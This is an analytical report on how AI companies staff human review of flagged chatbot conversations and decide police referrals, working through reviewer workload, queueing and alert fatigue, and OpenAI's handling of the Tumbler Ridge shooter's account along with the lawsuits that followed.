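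An average can also hide much worse results in some languages. In the hate speech study, kappa for telling violent from non-violent hate ranged from 0.45 to 0.79 depending on the language. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that an AI labeller on a video platform wrongly labelled 13.2% of harmless videos in its weakest language group, against a comparison figure of 8.6%. A human reviewer who doesn't know the local slang could easily make the same kind of mistake. Reporting results by language would reveal such mistakes if the experts checking the results speak the language. Using native speakers is the obvious remedy, though the annotators who judged Arabic posts still disagreed often.

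Role-play and fiction are another source of error. On Reddit, disputes were more concentrated in categories such as trolling, where a user's intent is hard to read. A company could test reviewers on this with pairs of cases in which the same violent passage appears once in a long collaboration on a novel and once among questions about a real neighbour. Upholding both flags would suggest that a reviewer is reacting to the violent language, while dismissing both would suggest that they accept fictional excuses too readily. Letting reviewers read the surrounding conversation is an obvious step, but there is little direct evidence on what else would improve these judgements.

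Long transcripts make all of this worse because a warning sign may be buried in ordinary conversation, as OpenAI acknowledges. Even in privacy policies, which are much shorter, the crowdworkers' most common error was to miss some or all examples of what they were looking for, possibly because they found one or two and moved on. A company can test for this by placing the same warning sign near the beginning, middle or end of otherwise similar transcripts. If reviewers mostly miss the ones in the middle, they are probably skimming, and the company should give them more time per case or divide the transcript between two people, although neither person would then see a pattern that runs through the whole conversation.

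## Working out how many flags reviewers can handle

Reviewers would catch some of these errors if they had more time for each conversation, but doubling the reading time also doubles the number of reviewers a company needs. That number depends mainly on how many harmless users the automated system flags, which can be huge for a service as large as ChatGPT even if the system is very accurate.

### A worked example with 900 million users

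ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). The other inputs in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that 90 of those users, or one in 10 million, are planning violence in a given week. The automated detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000. It therefore flags 81 people who are planning violence and about 90,000 who are not, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, compared with about one in 12 in the earlier example of 100,000 conversations. The share is lower because the threats are 2,000 times rarer, even though this detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless cases instead of 0.18%.

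At 15 minutes a case, the flags take about 22,500 hours a week to read. A full-time reviewer might have 30 hours a week for reading, after breaks, training and meetings, so the company needs about 750 reviewers at work each week. If 15% of staff are on holiday or ill in a typical week, it has to employ nearly 900.

If these reviewers catch 80% of the real cases and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless ones, about 65 real and 900 false cases go to investigators. About one case in 15 is then real, up from one in 1,100 before review. The detector and the reviewers together miss 25 of the 90 people planning violence (9 and 16 respectively). The reviewers may catch fewer than 80%, because people often miss very rare targets.

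If an investigator needs two hours for each of the 965 remaining cases, the company needs another 64 full-time people. OpenAI makes very roughly 15 police referrals a week, so either its investigators reject nearly everything they receive or its real numbers are very different from these.

### What changes the result

The 81 real threats hardly affect the workload, so a good approximation is:

reviewers ≈ weekly users × share of harmless users flagged × hours per case / reading hours per week

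With the numbers above, this is 900,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.25 / 30 = 750. The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change | Flags a week | Real threats flagged | Reviewers needed | Real cases passed on | False cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 81 | 750 | 65 | 900 |
| Lower threshold: catches 95%, flags 1 harmless user in 2,000 | 450,000 | 86 | 3,750 | 68 | 4,500 |
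| Higher threshold: catches 70%, flags 1 in 100,000 | 9,100 | 63 | 76 | 50 | 90 |
| 5 minutes a case | 90,000 | 81 | 250 | 65, if accuracy holds | 900, if accuracy holds |
| 30 minutes a case | 90,000 | 81 | 1,500 | 65 or more | 900 or fewer |
| Ten times as many people planning violence | 91,000 | 810 | 757 | 648 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold is a bad choice here because the company would need 3,000 more reviewers to pass on three or four more real cases, along with 3,600 more false ones. Raising it would cut the team by 90% but lose about 14 real cases. If the company kept all 750 reviewers after raising it, they would have two and a half hours for each remaining flag. But even if they never missed a threat, they would find only 63, because the detector would have discarded the rest.

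Cutting the reading time to five minutes means 500 fewer reviewers are needed, but they would probably be less accurate. If they caught 60% of real cases instead of 80%, they would escalate 49 real cases instead of 65. A company could measure the effect by giving the same test cases to reviewers with different time limits.

The base rate has almost no effect on staffing. With ten times as many people planning violence, the company needs only seven more reviewers, though the share of real cases among those reviewers pass on rises from 7% to 42%. So a long queue isn't evidence that many users are dangerous.

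The example also assumes that the detector flags each user at most once a week. If the same error rate applied to each message instead, and the average user sent 20 messages a week, there could be up to 20 times as many false flags, although many would concern the same people.

In this example, each additional 100 million users would require about 83 more reviewers, unless the detector improved. ChatGPT had close to 1 billion weekly users in July 2026, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

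### Why queues grow near full capacity

A team of 750 can keep up only if everyone spends all 30 hours reading and the flags arrive evenly. But flags arrive in bunches, and some cases take an hour, so the company needs spare capacity.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, who takes cases in the order they arrive. Flags arrive at random, and handling times vary randomly around an average. If *u* is the share of reading time the reviewer spends on cases, then:

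average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average handling time

When a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times the handling time, or one hour for 15-minute cases. At 95%, it is 19 times the handling time, or 4 hours and 45 minutes. Going from 80% to 95% lets the reviewer handle 19% more cases but makes the average wait almost five times as long. At 99%, the wait is nearly 25 hours of working time.

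The wait grows so quickly because a reviewer can catch up only during time that would otherwise be idle. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has 12 spare minutes an hour to clear a backlog, while one who is busy 95% of the time has three.

This formula overstates the wait for large teams. If ten reviewers share one queue and are busy 95% of the time, the average wait is only about 25 minutes, because someone usually finishes soon. With several hundred interchangeable reviewers, the wait falls to seconds. But reviewers who read different languages are not interchangeable, and flags can surge for everyone at once.

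Suppose conversations about a school shooting in the news double the number of false flags for one week. If the company keeps its reviewers 80% busy in normal weeks, it needs about 938 of them, and they would end that week about 67,000 cases behind and take three more weeks to catch up. A team of 790, which is normally 95% busy, would end it about 85,000 cases behind and take about 18 more weeks.

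The backlog grows as long as flags exceed capacity. If the 750 reviewers get 10% more flags than they can read, they fall behind by 9,000 cases a week. After four weeks there are 36,000 unread cases, probably including about 32 real threats, and a new flag waits nearly three days to be read.

### Real volumes, and which of them people read

OpenAI's best-documented figures are for its reports of child sexual abuse material and child endangerment to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). It filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024, 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Reports rose 69% between the last two periods, but ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026, so reports seem to have grown more slowly than use.

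People read some of this material, but the totals don't measure how much. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), human experts review material only when a classifier flags possible abuse. The totals include several reports about the same user or file, and supplements that staff compile when abuse may be ongoing. They exclude flags that reviewers dismissed, which also take time to read. Spending 15 minutes on every report filed in the first half of 2026 would occupy about 40 reviewers.

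OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in crisis are statistical estimates, not counts of cases that people read. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people. If reviewers spent 15 minutes reading one conversation from each of them, OpenAI would need 10,000 reviewers. That is a good reason for it to leave most of the response to ChatGPT.

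Social media companies have to publish moderator numbers by language under the EU's Digital Services Act. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by a network of groups that monitor online hate, collected these figures from reports published between December 2024 and February 2025:

| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
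| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 |

Meta had one reviewer for Maltese. YouTube had 5,747 people reviewing material for which language mostly didn't matter, such as images. The Media Leader describes a study that found no reported moderators for several EU languages at X, LinkedIn and Snapchat.

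These numbers are counts of people who review content, not of how much they read, and they are hard to compare. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that companies may count a moderator once for every language that person speaks. Many of Meta's Spanish-speaking moderators also handle content from outside the EU. X reported more moderators proficient in English than its total number of moderators.

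TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. Automated systems made 94.1% of about 104 million removals without human review. That leaves about 6 million removals involving human reviewers, or roughly 1,600 per moderator over six months. Their full workload was larger, because they must also have looked at many videos that they left up.

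TikTok's moderators deal with every kind of violation, while the 750 reviewers in the example look only for planned violence. But the example covers users worldwide, and a short video usually takes less time to judge than a long conversation.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many alerts, most of them false, may start to ignore them. Hospitals have studied this problem, which they call alert fatigue or alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded the alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units. In 31 days, 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. They did not measure how often nurses ignored real alarms.

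*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about such things as overdue tests. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their general workload had no clear effect.

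This evidence only partly applies to safety review. A hospital alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is doing something else, while reading flags is a reviewer's main job. But false flags make up 99.9% of the queue in the example, a higher share than for the heart alarms. The finding about repeats seems likely to apply. A reviewer who has dismissed four flags on the same horror writer will probably skim the fifth, which will usually be false too.

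Sending on too many weak cases can also overload the people who receive them. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated about one in 400 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 10% of the reports from technology companies lacked enough information to work out where the offence had happened. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in AI training data, none of which had usable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC wrote that Amazon's reports had improved significantly by early 2026.

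### Signs of overload

A growing backlog is the most obvious sign that reviewers have more flags than they can handle. The age of the oldest unread case is more useful to track than the average wait, because reviewers can keep the average low by handling easy new cases first. A company should also count cases it closes automatically when nobody reads them in time.

Published waiting times can hide a backlog. OpenAI reports the median time it took to act on reports of illegal content in the EU. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the median for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. If three subcategories had medians of zero, one and 72 hours, the published figure would be one hour, even if 90% of the reports were in the slowest subcategory.

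A team can also avoid a backlog by reading faster. If the number of flags rises by half, the staff stays the same and the queue doesn't grow, reviewers are probably spending a third less time on each case. Managers can check whether reviewers miss more test cases as a result. A fall in the share of flags that reviewers escalate is another warning that they may be rushing, because dismissing a case is usually quicker than writing it up. But it can also mean that the detector is flagging more harmless users.

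Quietly raising the threshold is harder to notice because it improves most of the other numbers. In the example, the higher threshold cuts the queue by 90% and raises the share of real threats among the cases passed on from 7% to 36%. The company would look more accurate while missing 14 more people who were planning violence. A sudden drop in flags per million users is a reason to check for a threshold change, and a record of every change and the reason for it would let managers see this kind of rationing.

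Overall accuracy won't reveal the problem either. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy but only 0.15% recall for its automated moderation of users' content, though its reporting had other problems and the recall figure could be a mistake.

Unanswered user reports may be another sign of overload. OpenAI failed to respond to 19 of 20 reports in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). But reports can also go unanswered because of a technical fault or because the company gives them low priority.

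### Ways to reduce the load

Ranking the queue by severity is probably the best first step, since it needs no extra staff. It shifts the longer waits to cases that are less likely to matter, though it does not shorten the average wait if cases take about equally long to read.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* gives the best evidence that ranking can work when software is bad at making the final decision. No classifier could reliably separate hateful tweets from harmless ones, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. The study then simulated moderators who read the highest-ranked tweets first, with tweets ranked by both their score and how much attention they were getting. With as many moderators as X had reported, this prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3%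 of X's annual revenue.

The simulation assumed that three people would review each tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour. It also combined tweets from September 2022 with staff numbers from late 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. Conversations take much longer to read than tweets, and planned violence is far rarer than hate speech, which made up 0.29% of tweets, so the costs don't apply to chatbots, though the general approach probably does.

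OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers mentions a Google classifier that gives images and videos a higher review priority the more likely they are to contain child sexual abuse material. Threats of violence need to be ranked by severity and urgency as well as likelihood. A 5% chance that someone will attack a school tonight should come before a 60% chance that someone has sent an insulting threat to a stranger. The company also needs to check the ranking by reading a random sample of low-ranked cases.

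Better detectors help the most in the long run, because the workload is almost proportional to the number of false flags. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless user in 100,000 and still caught 90% of those planning violence, 75 reviewers would be enough instead of 750. They might need more than 15 minutes a case, though, since the remaining false flags would probably be the most convincing ones.

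Removing duplicates is a cheaper improvement. Only 48% of the images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Once NCMEC's analysts have labelled a file, software recognises further copies, so staff can concentrate on new material. Text is harder to match because people reword it, but a company could still group all flags on one user into a single case, or recognise song lyrics and popular prompts that reviewers have already cleared. It should show the reviewer what is new since the last decision, because a horror writer who has already been flagged four times for fiction could be flagged again for a story that gives the victim a real address.

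Specialist queues should improve decisions on subjects such as suicide or extremism, and reviewers need to understand the user's language. But dividing the staff makes waits longer. If ten reviewers who share one queue and are busy 95% of the time are each given a separate queue, the average wait rises from about 25 minutes to 4 hours and 45 minutes. Training each person for two or three queues is usually better, because they can help when one fills up. Small language teams also need more spare capacity than large ones. If a team has only one Maltese reader, as Meta did, nobody can read Maltese cases when that person is on holiday.

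Surge staff can clear a temporary backlog. The 36,000 unread cases would take 100 extra reviewers three weeks, provided the permanent team could keep up with new flags. The extra reviewers need training before the surge, because training them during it takes experienced reviewers away from the queue. Adding reviewers also gives more people access to private conversations. Surge staff won't fix a permanent shortage, because the backlog will start growing again when they leave.

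## Deciding when to report a user to the police

In the best-documented referral decision so far, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT in June 2025 over violent conversations but did not report her to the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### Tumbler Ridge, from the flag to the shooting

In June 2025 Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and human reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent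 ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI closed her account and did not refer the case to the police.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but it found this account only after the shooting, when her name became public. The victims' lawyers argue that she hardly needed to hide. Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* that they quote a customer service message telling users how to register again after a deactivation, either after 30 days or immediately with another email address. OpenAI has described the second account as an evasion of its safeguards and promised to improve them.

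On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded at least 25 other people and killed herself.

On 26 February O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June. She added that the company had since revised its criteria and would refer the account if it discovered it today. In April chief executive Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police.

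### Who made the decision

The plaintiffs say that the reviewers wanted to call the police but their superiors overruled them. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports their claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, a complaint from December 2026 alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation.

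Some of the plaintiffs allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, who runs public relations and policy as chief global affairs officer, or with someone under him, and that Altman approved it. They allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon also denied that public relations or politics played any role, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane. In court, OpenAI has denied that Altman was involved. Kwon does not name the person who made the decision in the statement Bond quotes.

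No court has yet tested either account. Seven families sued in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By November, 41 suits were in federal court in California, including those filed by the province and the school district.

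OpenAI filed a first round of motions to dismiss in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*) and another on 18 November. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for advice on weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The hearing on OpenAI's motion is scheduled for 11 February 2027, and the court has not ruled on liability.

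### Judgement, threshold or authority

The failure to refer could have come from the reviewers' judgement, the written threshold or whoever had the final say, and each would need a different remedy.

Poor judgement by the reviewers seems the least likely explanation, because at least some of the staff who discussed the conversations recognised the danger. But outsiders don't know how often those staff recommended referrals. If the staff had recommended ten that month and nine concerned harmless users, their managers would have had some reason to doubt the tenth.

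The threshold for referral is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came nearly eight months after the June decision, so a manager could have applied this rule correctly and still decided against a referral. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today also suggests that the rule was the problem. However, this explanation suits OpenAI, which has already replaced the rule. OpenAI also reached its new verdict with hindsight, and a blind re-review would now be difficult because many reviewers would recognise the case.

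If a senior manager overruled sound advice to protect the company's image, better criteria would not have helped, because the same manager could still have overruled the advice. Even if OpenAI's denials are true, the people who had read the conversations apparently could not refer the user to the police themselves. Four months later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* gave users a different impression, describing a process in which a human reviewer who found an imminent threat could report the user to the police.

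### How OpenAI changed its criteria

OpenAI has published neither its old criteria nor the full current ones. O'Leary described a move towards criteria that do not depend on a stated target, means and timing, which suggests that those details used to matter a lot. Experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement helped OpenAI make the change.

Explicit details can be a poor guide to danger. A novelist may specify the school, the rifle and the date for a plot, while a real attacker may only ask about ammunition and complain about classmates. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of the messages in the Tumbler Ridge case mention neither the school nor any plaintiff. OpenAI offers this in its defence, but it also shows that a rule requiring a named target might have caught little.

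Flexible criteria produce more false positives. In the earlier example with 900 million users, 65 real cases and 900 false ones reach investigators each week. Suppose 30% of the people planning violence state a target, means and time, and 1% of the harmless users do too. Suppose also that a flexible assessment picks out 70% of the real cases and 10% of the false ones.

| Rule | Correct referrals a week | Wrongful referrals a week | Share correct |
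|---|---|---|---|
| Target, means and timing all required | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| Flexible assessment | 46 | 90 | 34% |

The flexible rule adds 26 correct referrals and 81 wrongful ones, or about three wrongful referrals for each correct one. The percentages are invented, but harmless users greatly outnumber dangerous ones even at this late stage, so referring a slightly larger share of them adds many wrongful referrals. Experts may improve the trade-off if they are better than reviewers at telling fantasy from intent, but OpenAI has published no data on whether they are.

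OpenAI's current policy, as the company described it in April 2026, still requires an "imminent and credible" risk. If the company would refer the June 2025 account today, it must be reading "imminent" loosely, since the attack was months away. Investigators could easily disagree about how loosely to read it.

### What the count of 200 referrals leaves out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, roughly one for every 5 million weekly users, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. As Rijo noted, the company did not disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new criteria increased referrals.

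Two other missing numbers would be more useful for judging the quality of the decisions. The first is how many cases investigators considered but declined to refer. If they considered 250 cases, they refer almost everything they see, but if they considered 20,000, they are very selective. The second is how many referrals the police later judged baseless. OpenAI has promised a regular safety report from early 2027 but has not committed to including either number.

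In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The figures for its own reports to the authorities cover a different period, but OpenAI now seems to contact the authorities about possible violence much more often than they contact it in an emergency.

OpenAI linked to news reports about two cases as evidence that referrals work. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, from Brazil, also shows how much harm a mistaken referral could do.

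### The Brazilian arrest

On 19 June 2026 police arrested a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo and accused him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support (Diário do Nordeste, *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão*, 2026). The police said that his conversations with ChatGPT over about two months also suggested plans for other attacks and for suicide (Diniz, *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, 2026). OpenAI had informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

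The man spent 54 days in custody. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) reports that he was released because the investigation was delayed, so his release does not show that the accusation was false. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. The referral may have saved a child's life if he did plan the murder, but otherwise it put an innocent man in jail and separated him from his son.

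His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies could change the meaning of a conversation. "Yes, do it at the river" reads like a plan on its own, but the user could be choosing between two endings ChatGPT offered for a crime story. The replies could also make a case look worse, for example if ChatGPT asked whether the user was serious and the user said yes.

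OpenAI has made a similar complaint. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, it accuses the plaintiffs of quoting Van Rootselaar's conversations selectively and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

A company should therefore send police both sides of the relevant exchange, with enough of what came before to show whether the user was writing fiction, joking or asking for help. It does not have to send everything, since a user's messages about an affair or an illness, for example, usually have no bearing on the threat. If the company leaves something out, it should tell the police what kind of material it withheld so that they can ask for it through the courts.

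### How low the threshold should be

The main argument for a low threshold is that a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary police visit. A Florida case shows what a referral can achieve. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck) describes a man, Darren Zhou, who according to a police affidavit had repeatedly told ChatGPT since March that he would rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which told local police in May. The police identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous, menacing texts. He received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. Nobody can know whether he would have killed her, but the police could act on the harassment.

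The risk of a wrongful or useless police encounter is the most direct argument for a high threshold. In April 2026 a French tactical police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* reports that police found no weapon and that prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history, and the authorities then sent him to hospital against his will. Particle News credits the FBI with detecting the exchange, so it is unclear whether OpenAI referred him. The case is hard to judge because he may have needed treatment, but sending a tactical unit is a dangerous way to get someone treated.

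A simple calculation shows why reasonable people disagree. Let *p* be the probability that the user will attack someone, *B* the average benefit of referring a real attacker and *C* the average harm of referring a harmless user. A referral does more good than harm if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose an attack is 500 times as bad as a wrongful referral and police stop one in five of the attacks they hear about. Then *B* is 100 times *C*, and the company should refer anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking. If an attack is only 50 times as bad, or if police stop only one in 50, the threshold rises to about 9%. Both thresholds are far below what most people would call a credible threat. In the earlier example, about 7% of the cases that reach investigators are real, so with a 1% threshold the company could end up referring nearly all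 those cases, or about 50,000 a year.

At that volume the police would have to ignore most referrals or investigate them badly. They would then stop a smaller share of real attacks, which lowers *B* and raises the right threshold. OpenAI's current rate of about 15 referrals a week, spread over many countries, is far too low to overwhelm the police. But other AI companies also make referrals, and a small force could struggle with several vague referrals from abroad.

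The calculation also leaves out chilled disclosure, where people stop confiding violent thoughts because they fear the police. This affects far more people than the company refers to the police. Most people who tell a chatbot that they want to hurt someone probably never will, and some may calm down or seek help because of the conversation. If they move to a chatbot that nobody monitors, they lose that benefit, and the company can no longer see the few who are dangerous.

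There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. The Tumbler Ridge case hints that dangerous users may switch to other AI tools. OpenAI says that after a series of cautious answers, Van Rootselaar complained about the new model, said she would use other AI tools and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). But she was reacting to ChatGPT's answers, not to the risk of a referral, and OpenAI is using the episode to defend itself in court.

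OpenAI was probably right to lower its threshold after June 2025. When several trained people have read a conversation and think the user may kill someone, the probability that the user will do so is likely to be well above a few per cent. The case for referring people on weaker evidence is much less clear, particularly in countries where police tend to respond with force. Sending more detail to fewer police forces would probably help more than sending more names.

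### Whether an AI company has a duty to warn

OpenAI refers users to the police voluntarily, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want the court to hold that it had a legal duty to act. They rely on a rule for psychotherapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

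In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. Depending on the case, they may have to warn the victim, call the police or do something else. A later California statute limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

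Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor Altman nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre). The First Amendment argument seems to apply more to what ChatGPT wrote than to whether OpenAI's staff should have called the police.

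The point about licences is correct, but a court could still recognise a new duty for similar reasons. Therapists have a duty because they learn of a danger that others can't see and can act on it. OpenAI's staff were in a comparable position, because they had read Van Rootselaar's conversations and, in June 2025, debated calling the police. OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge because of the staff debate.

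There are also good reasons not to copy the therapist's duty. A therapist knows the patient's name and history and can ask whether the patient owns a gun, while a reviewer works from a transcript and cannot question the user. The therapist's duty requires an identifiable victim, which is another obstacle for the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. If Van Rootselaar never named the school or a victim, OpenAI could escape liability even if the therapist's duty applied to it.

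A badly designed duty could also make people less safe. If it applied only after an employee had read a conversation, companies would have a reason to have employees read fewer conversations. If companies were liable for every missed attack but never for a wrongful referral, they would report almost every flagged user. A narrower duty might apply only when trained reviewers conclude that a threat is serious, and might protect companies that follow a reasonable written procedure. It would still need a rule to stop companies from avoiding the duty by not reviewing conversations.

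Privacy law is probably not a strong excuse for not reporting a user to the police. In the dispute over the chat logs, OpenAI invoked the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it lets companies give messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

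### Choosing a procedure

Whatever the courts decide, a company has to settle how it will make these decisions before an urgent case arrives. Written criteria should ask separately how serious the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it could happen, rather than cover all three with one vague word such as "imminent". They should also include borderline examples, such as a user who has a gun and a grievance but names no target. Publishing the full criteria would help attackers avoid detection, but publishing an outline would let outsiders judge whether the threshold is sensible.

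One named person should be responsible for each decision, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person should not work in public relations or government affairs, where a referral can look like a publicity problem. Lawyers can advise without having a veto. A company could make it harder to refuse a referral than to approve one. For example, the head of investigations could call the police without further approval, while rejecting an investigator's recommendation would take two senior people and a written reason. This would lead to more false positives, so someone should regularly check the referrals that only one person approved.

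Staff who disagree with a decision should be able to record their reasons, the time and the answer they received. Without such a record, a company may struggle to show that it took a warning seriously, though its lawyers may dislike keeping one because it could end up in court. If two investigators wanted to refer a user to the police and were overruled, the company should watch especially closely for a new account and reopen the case if it finds one. In May 2026 OpenAI employees were again reportedly raising alarms inside the company about failures to alert the police, according to AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026).

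Deadlines for this decision matter because some threats are tied to a date. Zhou told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend "by the end of this month". If he wrote this in March, as Asia Business Daily's account suggests, the month had ended well before the FBI contacted local police in May. The date OpenAI first flagged him and the length of each step are not public. A company might allow one hour to decide on a threat that could be carried out today and two days for a less urgent one. If nobody decides in time, the investigator's recommendation should take effect. Direct contacts with police forces would save more time, and OpenAI has promised to set them up in Canada.

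The company should then ask the police what they found, perhaps after a month and again after a year. Arrests alone are a poor guide to whether a referral was right, so it should also find out whether the user had a weapon, had contacted the target or was writing fiction. The company should also follow up on cases it chose not to refer. It could compare the names of those account holders with the names of people charged with serious violence, although some users would reasonably object to such a search.

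## How people with access to private data have misused it

An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access, whether by choice or because of a bribe or pressure. For example, someone running a search that compared users' names with criminal charges could easily abuse it by adding the name of an ex-wife or a neighbour. The best-documented cases of insider misuse come from home cameras, cryptocurrency, social media and online retail. Those businesses hold different data from AI companies, but people in safety review could have the same motives for misusing their access.

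| Motive | Documented case | What it could look like in safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or stalking | Ring, 2017 to 2018 | Reading an ex-partner's chats |
| Money | Coinbase, disclosed in 2025 | Selling an executive's or celebrity's conversations |
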